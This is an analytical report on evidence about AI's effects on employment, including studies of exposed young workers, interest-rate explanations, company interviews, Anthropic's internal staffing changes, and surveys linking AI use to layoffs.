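Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, tested their observed exposure score against the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest scores and the 30 percent who score zero. The gap between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small rise for exposed workers is indistinguishable from zero.

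Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, so they would have noticed a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. But the exposed group holds a quarter of American jobs, or more than 40 million, so AI could have put some 400,000 of those workers out of a job and they could still have found no effect.

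Unemployment figures would also miss most of what the payroll study found. Someone who leaves college and finds no work may have no previous occupation for the survey to record, or may go back to college and not count as unemployed. So Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate stayed at about 2 percent a month for jobs with no exposure, but fell by about half a percentage point in 2024 for highly exposed jobs. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for highly exposed jobs was 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed jobs. That result is only just statistically significant, and there was no such drop for workers over 25.

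The young people who didn't start exposed jobs may have stayed where they were, taken different jobs or gone back to college. People also misreport job changes in surveys. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of this result in March 2026 because it had swapped the two groups' labels. Most of the finding's credibility comes from its agreement with the payroll study, which covers far more workers and uses a different kind of data. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its product hasn't put people out of work, but its economists did report the slower hiring.

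The government's projections of weaker job growth in occupations with high observed exposure add little evidence on whether those occupations have lost jobs, because they are forecasts. Yin and Ogut also showed that the link between exposure and projected growth depends heavily on whose AI use the exposure score is based on.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

If AI caused these problems, they shouldn't have started before people had AI tools. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the problems did start earlier. Their main evidence is monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state, they estimated a worker's risk of claiming in each of 22 broad occupation groups by dividing the number of claimants by the number of people employed.

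Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a much lower risk of claiming unemployment than workers in fields such as construction, where work is seasonal. That gap began to shrink quickly in early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. Risk in the most exposed occupations was rising months before ChatGPT's release and leveled off in the quarters after it. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured exposure with data on actual Claude use. So people in the occupations that now use Claude heavily were already becoming more likely to claim unemployment before Claude or ChatGPT was on the market. Whatever caused that rise would create a link between AI use and job losses even if AI had no effect.

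Unemployment claims leave out graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same point after graduating, and this gap began before ChatGPT was released. These graduates were also under-represented in better-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak job market for graduates more than a problem specific to AI.

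Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whom Frank and colleagues cite, also found from job postings that occupations exposed to AI had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release. Postings for junior and senior roles in these occupations fell at similar rates, which conflicts with the idea that AI replaces beginners first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT, but they argue that the earlier movement can't account for the later one. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that decline brought it back to about its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. A return to normal should not have caused the further 17-point fall.

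In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen concede that other factors probably caused at least part of the decline before 2024 in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. When they compare more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removes the effects of anything common to the whole firm, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024.

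The two sides are partly measuring different things. Unemployment claims count people who lost a job, while the payroll study finds that exposed young workers are being hired less often but are not losing jobs any faster. A drop in hiring would not show up in the claims. The LinkedIn data could show one, but the job start dates end in December 2024, so they cover only the beginning of the period in which the within-firm decline appears. It is quite possible that a slump unrelated to AI began in 2022 and that AI has since made it worse for young people. Neither study rules this out, and Frank and colleagues note that employers may respond to what they expect AI to do, so no single date separates the period before AI affected jobs from the period after.

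### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

Several things happened in 2022 that could have hurt the same occupations. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March. Technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, started to cut back. A change in tax law that year made firms deduct the cost of software development over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues list all three without claiming that any one was decisive.

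Their test of interest rates is the strongest evidence for a cause other than AI. The rise in exposed workers' unemployment risk closely follows the central bank's rate. When they leave interest rates out of their model, ChatGPT's release appears to have had a large effect on exposed workers. When they let rates affect exposed occupations differently from others, the period after ChatGPT explains almost nothing more. But there is only one national interest rate, and it happened to climb as AI tools were spreading, so this test can't fully separate the effects of the two.

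Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined which occupations suffer most when interest rates rise. Construction does, and it has little exposure to AI. Jobs more exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to interest rates, and controlling for interest-rate exposure leaves their estimate for young workers at about −18 points. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. However, their interest-rate measure comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly hit industries that make goods, so it may understate what the 2022 increases did to technology and finance.

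Controlling for education reduces their estimate more than any other control they tried. When they compare only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth falls from 18 points to 9. In the sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Recent graduates may have been hurt by something other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists treat the estimates with and without the education control as the ends of a range. In support of an AI effect, they find a similar split among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, with the least exposed growing and the most exposed shrinking.

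A general hiring freeze could also produce this pattern. Economists at the St. Louis Fed describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, which is hardest on people who don't have a job yet. Many exposed occupations require a degree, so young people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a freeze would hurt these workers more than young people in other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree.

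Studies using different data disagree about whether remote work or AI better explains the fall in entry-level hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work does, perhaps because juniors are harder to train at a distance. According to Steele and Cruz, the correlation in that study between whether a job can be done remotely and whether generative AI can do it was 0.7, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. Nobody has yet shown which data set is misleading.

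### How the picture moved in 2026

Over the year to August 2026, the raw gap for young workers grew from 15 to 19 percent, but the estimate that controls for what happened at each firm became less certain. In the first version of the paper, young workers in the most exposed fifth had fallen about 11 percent behind less exposed colleagues at the same firms. With the same method and the corrected, updated data, the figure is about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12 percent. The change comes partly from better matching of job titles to occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the change and now emphasize the raw gap, which needs no modeling choices but doesn't control for other factors.

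The payroll sample also isn't very representative of the country, because it leans toward large firms and occupations with high AI exposure. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth differed by 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey. ADP also supports the Stanford lab financially.

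The payroll data and the survey disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration, where the payroll data show exposed young workers slightly behind and the survey shows them far ahead. Part of that difference may come from the Census Bureau's revised method of weighting the 2024 survey. Young people may also be finding work at small or new companies that the payroll sample doesn't cover. In professional services, information and finance, the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey, so the finding for office industries looks fairly solid, but the 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

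The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much larger effect, a change in how many people work in each occupation across the whole economy. Its researchers, writing for Brookings, expected that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the jobs at greatest risk. In 33 months of data, they found a broadly stable labor market. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but this began before AI was common at work. The lab also found that measures of exposure, automation and augmentation had no visible relationship to changes in employment or unemployment (key findings reprinted in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, 2025).

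The Yale result is compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. An 11 percent fall in that group is at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample, which would hardly show up in the overall mix. The Yale result rules out the widespread losses that some executives have predicted, at least up to August 2025, but it can't show whether entry-level jobs in a few occupations are disappearing.

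### Pay

A company that needs less of a worker's skill could cut pay instead of jobs, but there is little sign of this so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Starting pay for young new hires was not obviously related to exposure.

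Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers also change salaries slowly, so pay may respond later. In Autor and Thompson's theory, the effects on pay could cancel out if AI is taking over both simple and expert tasks. Steele and Cruz report some support for the theory from Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, which found that after ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

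Frank and colleagues found a clearer change in graduates' first jobs. Before ChatGPT, graduates who entered more exposed occupations earned more than similar graduates in less exposed ones, and that advantage has since shrunk by about 70 percent. The salaries are estimates from a model built by the data company Revelio Labs, based on details such as job title, employer and location, and the researchers could not check them against actual earnings. They also found that graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills AI is good at got jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT, which would be surprising if AI had made those skills worthless.

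Steele and Cruz found that, among jobs with heavy Claude use, those with more augmentative use pay modestly better. They compared different jobs at one time, so the finding doesn't show that augmentative use raises pay. People in better-paid jobs may simply have more reason to stay involved in the work.

### Programmers

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, and people use Claude for coding more than for anything else. If heavy AI use predicts job losses, programmers should be losing jobs.

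Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen steeply since late 2022, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to "various factors", not AI alone. The government classifies software developers and programmers as separate occupations, and developers do more design work, but most of the available evidence covers developers or computing as a whole.

The timing fits the other explanations at least as well. Job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Unemployment risk in computing began rising at the same time, then leveled off or fell nationally after ChatGPT's release. It kept rising in a few states, including California and Washington, where Frank and colleagues say they can't exclude AI as a contributor. Computing was also the field most affected by the pandemic hiring boom and the tax change. GitHub's coding assistant became publicly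 available in June 2022, after the downturn began.

The evidence on pay is also mixed. After ChatGPT's release, young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the difference has since narrowed. Companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay among the young developers who remained.

Programmers are therefore a poor test case. They were heavy users of AI and their job market did weaken, but the weakening started too early for their use of AI to have caused all of it. The broader result for young workers doesn't depend on them either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped all computing occupations, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth was 19.0 points instead of 19.3. Dropping technology companies reduced it to 16.6. The shortfall therefore also affects young people in exposed jobs outside computing, in jobs like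 receptionist and bookkeeper.

### Customer service representatives

Customer service representatives rank second in observed exposure, and the case for automation is stronger here because companies already send some of the work to AI through their own software. Payroll data charted by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, show that employment among the youngest representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment among older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown. The US government expects customer service jobs to keep declining until 2034, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine.

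An American company can also cut its support staff by moving the work abroad. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the Philippine call center industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. Outsource Accelerator promotes outsourcing, but Fortune (2026) also took the growth seriously enough to ask economists to explain it.

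One explanation is that AI makes it easier to move work abroad. Fortune describes earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks something similar may now be happening with labor, since companies can hire abroad more easily when language is less of an obstacle. If she is right, an American clerk could lose her job because of AI even though a person in Manila now does the work. Her usage log would look the same if software were about to replace her.

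Others argue, according to Fortune, that AI's weaknesses will keep call centers in business. If so, clerks' heavy use of AI would be weak evidence that it can replace them.

Among the occupations near the top of the usage rankings, customer service comes closest to combining heavy AI use, falling employment and a plausible mechanism linking them. But in the payroll data, employment has clearly fallen only among the youngest representatives, and offshoring could explain some of that decline. Employment among older representatives has held up so far, although a manager who treated an observed exposure of 70 percent as a forecast would have expected them to lose jobs too.

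## What companies did with roles and hiring after adopting AI

Payroll records show that employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but they don't show why. Managers can at least give their reasons. In late 2026 Anthropic published two studies of how companies changed their staffing after adopting AI, one about its customers and one about its own employees. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both, since the companies studied use its product.

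### Many companies hired less, and few dismissed anyone

The customer study is *Working with AI*, for which Anthropic interviewed people at 58 American companies. They included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies, manufacturers and publishers, as well as startups built around AI. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the researchers chose companies for variety, so the counts don't describe the economy as a whole. The fullest account of the counts is in Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), from a Chinese business news site:

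| What the company did | Companies out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Hired less because of AI | About 39 |
| Cut contractors | 9 |
| Dismissed staff who firmly resisted AI | 5 |
| Eliminated posts through automation and dismissed the people in them | 2 |

A few companies said that AI had led them to hire more. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about a third of the reductions in hiring came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. Most of the rest came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. Six startups estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many people without AI. They could only guess at this, and a startup that had to pay four times as many people might have built a smaller product instead.

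The interviewees said AI was most useful for getting more done. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut costs and 7 percent directly helped staff, mostly by removing tedious work. Only 1 percent gave staff more time off.

A company whose staff get more done can fill extra orders without hiring anyone, so output can rise while hiring falls. But Faisal reports that only about half of the output-raising uses sped up or extended existing work, while the rest improved products or created new ones. Together with the cost-cutting uses, those that sped up or extended existing work make up a little under half of all the uses with a clear benefit. These are the uses most likely to reduce the need for staff, and a count of tokens would not distinguish them from the others.

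### Automation from above and experiments from below

Anthropic contrasts two ways companies adopted AI. In top-down automation, managers pick a process and set up AI to do it. In bottom-up experimentation, employees find uses in their own work and often build small tools for themselves.

Managers at one company introduced an agent that checks documents against the company's approval rules. They expected the agent to double the reviewers' speed and cut the following year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, but others still take more than ten. Managers also struggled to persuade people to take on twice the work and considered offering gift cards.

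Small differences in speed have large effects on a hiring plan like this one. Suppose the company has 50 reviewers and expects twice as many documents next year. It would have to hire 50 more people at the old speed and nobody at double the speed. If reviewers became 50 percent faster, it would need about 67 of them, so it would have to hire 17. Whether the 90 percent cut would work therefore depended on how much work the reviewers would accept, as well as on what the agent could do.

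Top-down automation also depends on the experts it threatens, who have to write the prompts, design the workflow and judge the AI's answers. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating would be like building their own coffin. Workers also feel watched. Some supervisors start the day with an AI-written report on each person's workload and error rate, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. An engineering executive said that employees now have to make their work understandable to the boss's AI agent as well as to the boss.

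Workers who experimented on their own built more unusual and more personal tools. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates. Of the roughly 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could classify, 80 percent automated something people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. This automation is small in scale and mostly covers chores within a job.

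Some companies stopped experiments for reasons unrelated to what AI could do. An equipment manufacturer could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. A law firm's operations director gave up on building a recruitment tool when maintaining it looked more expensive than a subscription at $30 to $100 a month.

Neither Huxiu nor Faisal describes a company that used its logs to find the best of these experiments and apply them to everyone. However, two partners at a law firm noticed that an assistant named Mark, a heavy AI user, wrote better letters than his colleagues. When they called him in to talk about his use of AI, he feared for his job, but they wanted to know how he wrote his prompts. He refused to tell them.

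The uses that interviewees valued most usually involved larger changes to people's roles. At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and compile a daily report for clients. An agent now does this, and the managers talk to clients about the project's more important questions. Other companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so that one person could look after a product from start to finish. That person's AI use and responsibility both rise, but the company may need fewer people for each product, which would not be visible in the log of that person's AI use.

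### When one person's AI use replaces another person's work

An employer that uses heavy AI use to predict which jobs will be automated may look at the wrong people. One company in the study decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the company's database themselves with AI. The extra AI use would appear in the executives' logs, although the company eliminated the analysts' jobs. Neely objects that junior analysts learn to question the results by writing and defending those queries.

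The same thing happens with contractors. A financial company cut more than 100 offshore data and development contractors, and an executive at another company said it had dropped an overseas design firm because AI was faster, better and cheaper. The second company's AI logs would show its own employees making designs, but the people who lost the work worked for a firm in another country. A forecast based on those logs might identify the employees who took over the work as the ones at risk.

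Anthropic's observed exposure score captures work that shifts from one person to another better than an employer's record of each person's AI use does. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks and not to people, so an executive's database query would count toward an analyst's occupation. The score also picks up some of the work that customers used to pay for and now do themselves with AI, which a per-employee dashboard would miss.

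### What happened at Anthropic

For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers and colleagues had personnel records, data on what the company's AI agents did, calendars, Slack messages and hiring managers' notes on candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. Few researchers have had such detailed records of both AI use and hiring at one company.

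At Anthropic, AI agents began to log more working hours than employees in May 2026, and by August they logged six hours for every employee hour. Employees spend about 22 percent of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff, according to ifeng's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

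These are shares of a growing workforce, so they don't show that Anthropic dismissed junior staff or has fewer of them. If Anthropic had 1,000 technical employees in early 2025, 210 of them junior, and its technical staff then doubled, a 14 percent share would be 280 people. The number of junior staff would have fallen only if the technical staff grew by less than 50 percent. Promoting junior engineers also lowers the share.

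The fall in junior hiring may have other explanations. Agents worked fewer hours than employees until May 2026, more than a year after the start of the period in which junior hiring fell. If much of the fall came before then, managers were probably acting on what they expected agents to do soon, or on something unrelated to AI. Hiring managers also now emphasize autonomy and judgment more, relative to technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan, and experienced candidates can demonstrate autonomy and judgment more easily.

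To test whether usage predicts which jobs change, one could rank Anthropic's roles by how heavily people used Claude in early 2025, then check whether hiring fell most in the roles at the top. Adding a measure of how complex the work was would show whether difficult use matters more than routine use. Wilmers and colleagues had the kinds of records needed, but their key findings don't include this comparison. They followed individual employees over time and found that people produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Following the same people rules out the explanation that productive people simply adopted the tools first, but the finding is about output, not what happened to the role.

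Technical staff, who are probably the heaviest AI users at Anthropic, fell from 61 to 56 percent of its workforce. If their number doubled, the rest of the company grew to about two and a half times its old size. This rough comparison is what one would expect if heavy use predicted less hiring, but Anthropic gives two reasons for the falling share, and only one involves AI. A growing company needs proportionally more people in functions such as sales and finance, and coding tools let non-technical staff build their own software. If the second reason matters, engineers, like the junior analysts, are losing work partly because of other people's AI use.

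The comparison also doesn't capture the larger change in hiring, between junior and senior technical staff. Senior engineers direct agents too, so a ranking by token use could easily put both groups near the top, even though Anthropic now hires relatively more of one and fewer of the other.

### Why Anthropic is an unusual company

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the economy because it has rebuilt its work around AI, though its staff have unusual attitudes toward AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of Americans say it cuts the time some task takes by at least three quarters.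 The survey covered 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*).

A manager who expects AI to do most junior work within a few years has a reason to stop hiring juniors now, even if AI can't do the work yet. Amodei had predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Some of the change at Anthropic may therefore have happened because its managers believed this forecast. Staff also described constant pressure to move as fast as possible and to do everything with Claude, so their heavy use is partly due to company policy.

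The agents' hours are also hard to interpret. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An hour of agent time may replace a lot of human work, or it may produce a long document that nobody reads. Wilmers and colleagues concede that more code isn't necessarily better code, though they have seen no sign that quality has fallen.

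Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. A report that agents have taken over work once done by junior engineers also advertises the agents. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's explanation for the hiring figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

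Some employers have announced cuts to existing staff and named AI as the reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts in the United States by the reason the employer gives. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) lists AI as the reason for 6,280 of the 71,321 cuts announced in November 2025, or about 9 percent. In March 2026 AI was the most common reason, with 15,341 cuts, or 25 percent of the total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

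Total announced job cuts did not surge along with the share attributed to AI. Employers announced 217,362 cuts in the first quarter of 2026, the fewest for a first quarter since 2022. Challenger's chief revenue officer said that, excluding the federal government's large layoffs in early 2025, announcements in 2026 were closely following the previous year's pattern. This fits better with some employers citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway than with AI causing a wave of extra layoffs, though AI could also have caused more layoffs while other causes faded.

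Employers can gain by attributing job cuts or slower hiring to AI, because investors may prefer a company that automates to one that hired too many people. The finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people", as Neely reports. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its staff in early 2026 and named AI as the reason. The AI podcast SmarterX (2026) polled its audience about Block's cuts, and 30 percent said they were mostly a correction for pandemic over-hiring and that AI was a convenient story. The poll reflects only the opinions of people who follow AI news, but over-hiring was widespread in technology companies and is a plausible cause.

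Microsoft cut 4,800 positions and insisted that AI was not replacing those jobs, according to a headline carried in Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. Meta's layoffs came in the same week as its keystroke-recording program, so the agents it planned to train on those recordings could not yet have been doing the laid-off workers' jobs, although other AI tools might have been.

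To show that AI replaced workers, a company would need evidence that software was already doing their tasks before the cut, at about the same volume and without the work moving to cheaper staff elsewhere. Such evidence is most likely to be found in customer support, where companies already send many queries to AI. An American technical support specialist quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reported being laid off because the company "wanted to replace me with an AI system". That is evidence of the company's intention, as the worker understood it, but not of whether the system could do the job. The case of the company that dropped its overseas design firm is stronger because its executive said AI was already doing the work, though nothing else supports the claim.

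Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 American workers in February 2026. Of the 660 who were unemployed because of a layoff, only 1 percent, or about seven people, named AI or automation as the main cause. NDTV describes this as a sharp contrast with Challenger's finding that AI was the top reason for job cuts.

The two figures are closer than they look. American employers laid off or discharged about 1.9 million people in March 2026, according to government data cited by Gallup, and Challenger's 15,341 AI-related cuts are about 0.8 percent of that. Challenger counts only announced cuts, which are a small part of all layoffs, and AI accounted for a quarter of them. The comparison is rough, since announced cuts can take months to happen and may never happen in full. But neither source suggests that AI is the stated reason for more than a small share of layoffs.

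Workers may also not know why they lost their jobs. Many cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and Gallup notes that AI may have influenced those decisions. According to Fortune (2026), McCrory, the Anthropic economist, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. Amodei had suggested that same month that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

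### Why people who don't use AI lost their jobs more often

In Gallup's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell found that laid-off workers used AI less often than people with jobs. Non-users, defined as people who used AI once a year or less, made up 62 percent of laid-off workers and 50 percent of the employed. Frequent users made up 22 percent of the laid-off and 28 percent of the employed. The odds of being in the laid-off group were therefore about 1.6 times as high for non-users as for everyone else. If heavy AI use marked the people whom employers were about to replace, laid-off workers should have been the heavier users.

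The gap in layoff risk was widest in the technology industry. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports that Gallup estimated an 18 percent probability of being laid off for technology workers who used AI less than monthly, and about 6 percent for those who used it at least monthly. Across the workforce, the link between AI use and layoffs remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and the time since the person lost the job.

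This doesn't prove that using AI protects anyone. Gallup says differences in skills, type of role or other unmeasured factors could explain the gap. Employers that cut staff may try to keep their best people, who may also be quicker to pick up new tools. Within a technology company, the non-users may mostly work in departments the company cut for other reasons.

The survey also counts people as laid off only if they were still out of work when Gallup asked. Suppose ten out of 100 AI users and ten out of 100 non-users are laid off, and seven of the ten users but only four of the ten non-users find new jobs before the survey. The survey would then count three laid-off users and six laid-off non-users. Non-users would appear twice as likely to be laid off, when they were only slower to find new jobs. Accounting for the time since the layoff doesn't solve this, because people who have found new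 jobs are no longer in the laid-off group.

At some companies, though, using AI probably does make an employee's job safer, even if the tool does nothing for their work. Five of the 58 companies in Anthropic's customer study had dismissed people who resisted AI, and others make promotion depend on using it.

None of this contradicts the idea that heavy use marks a role as vulnerable, because the risk to a person and the risk to a role are different things. Suppose a company employs 100 support clerks, of whom 60 use AI heavily, and 100 repair technicians, of whom 10 do. AI lets it run the support desk with 70 clerks, and it mostly dismisses those who don't use the tool:

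| | Heavy AI users | Everyone else | Share of the team dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support clerks | 6 of 60 dismissed | 24 of 40 dismissed | 30% |
| Repair technicians | 0 of 10 dismissed | 2 of 90 dismissed | 2% |
| Both teams | 6 of 70 (9%) | 26 of 130 (20%) | 16% |

In a survey of both teams, heavy users would be less than half as likely to lose their jobs. Yet the team that used AI most lost 30 percent of its people, while the other team lost almost nobody. A clerk would be right to learn the tool based on the survey, but a manager would be wrong to conclude from it that the support desk was safe.

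The protection also depends on using AI more than one's colleagues do. If all 100 clerks used AI heavily and the company still needed only 70, it would have to choose which 30 to cut on some other basis. AI use can shift the risk from one clerk to another without reducing the number of jobs the company cuts.

The cuts would also raise the share of heavy users in the log from 60 percent of the clerks to 77 percent (54 out of 70), although nobody had started using the tool. An analyst who had only the average for current staff might mistake this rise for growing enthusiasm.

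### Posts that never open

Most of the companies in Anthropic's customer study adjusted in a way that is harder to notice than dismissals. If 15 percent of a support desk's clerks leave each year and the company replaces none of them, 100 clerks become about 72 in two years without any dismissals. The remaining clerks' AI usage logs might still show steady use and rising output. If a company stays at 100 clerks when it would otherwise have grown to 150, no one disappears from the logs.

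This may be why evidence from inside companies shows such mild effects. Companies can freeze hiring without announcing it, and the applicants affected never hear that the post might have existed. A freeze also shifts the harm from automation toward new applicants, so current staff may be right to say in surveys that they feel fairly secure, even as the next graduating class finds fewer openings.

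To see the change, an employer would need records other than its AI logs. It could compare this year's hiring plan with the one it made before it bought the software, then add the vacancies it left open and the contracts it ended. For the document reviewers, this comparison would show the canceled hiring before any reviewer's workload changed. But hiring plans depend on growth forecasts, and a manager who hires less because business is slow could attribute the cut to AI.
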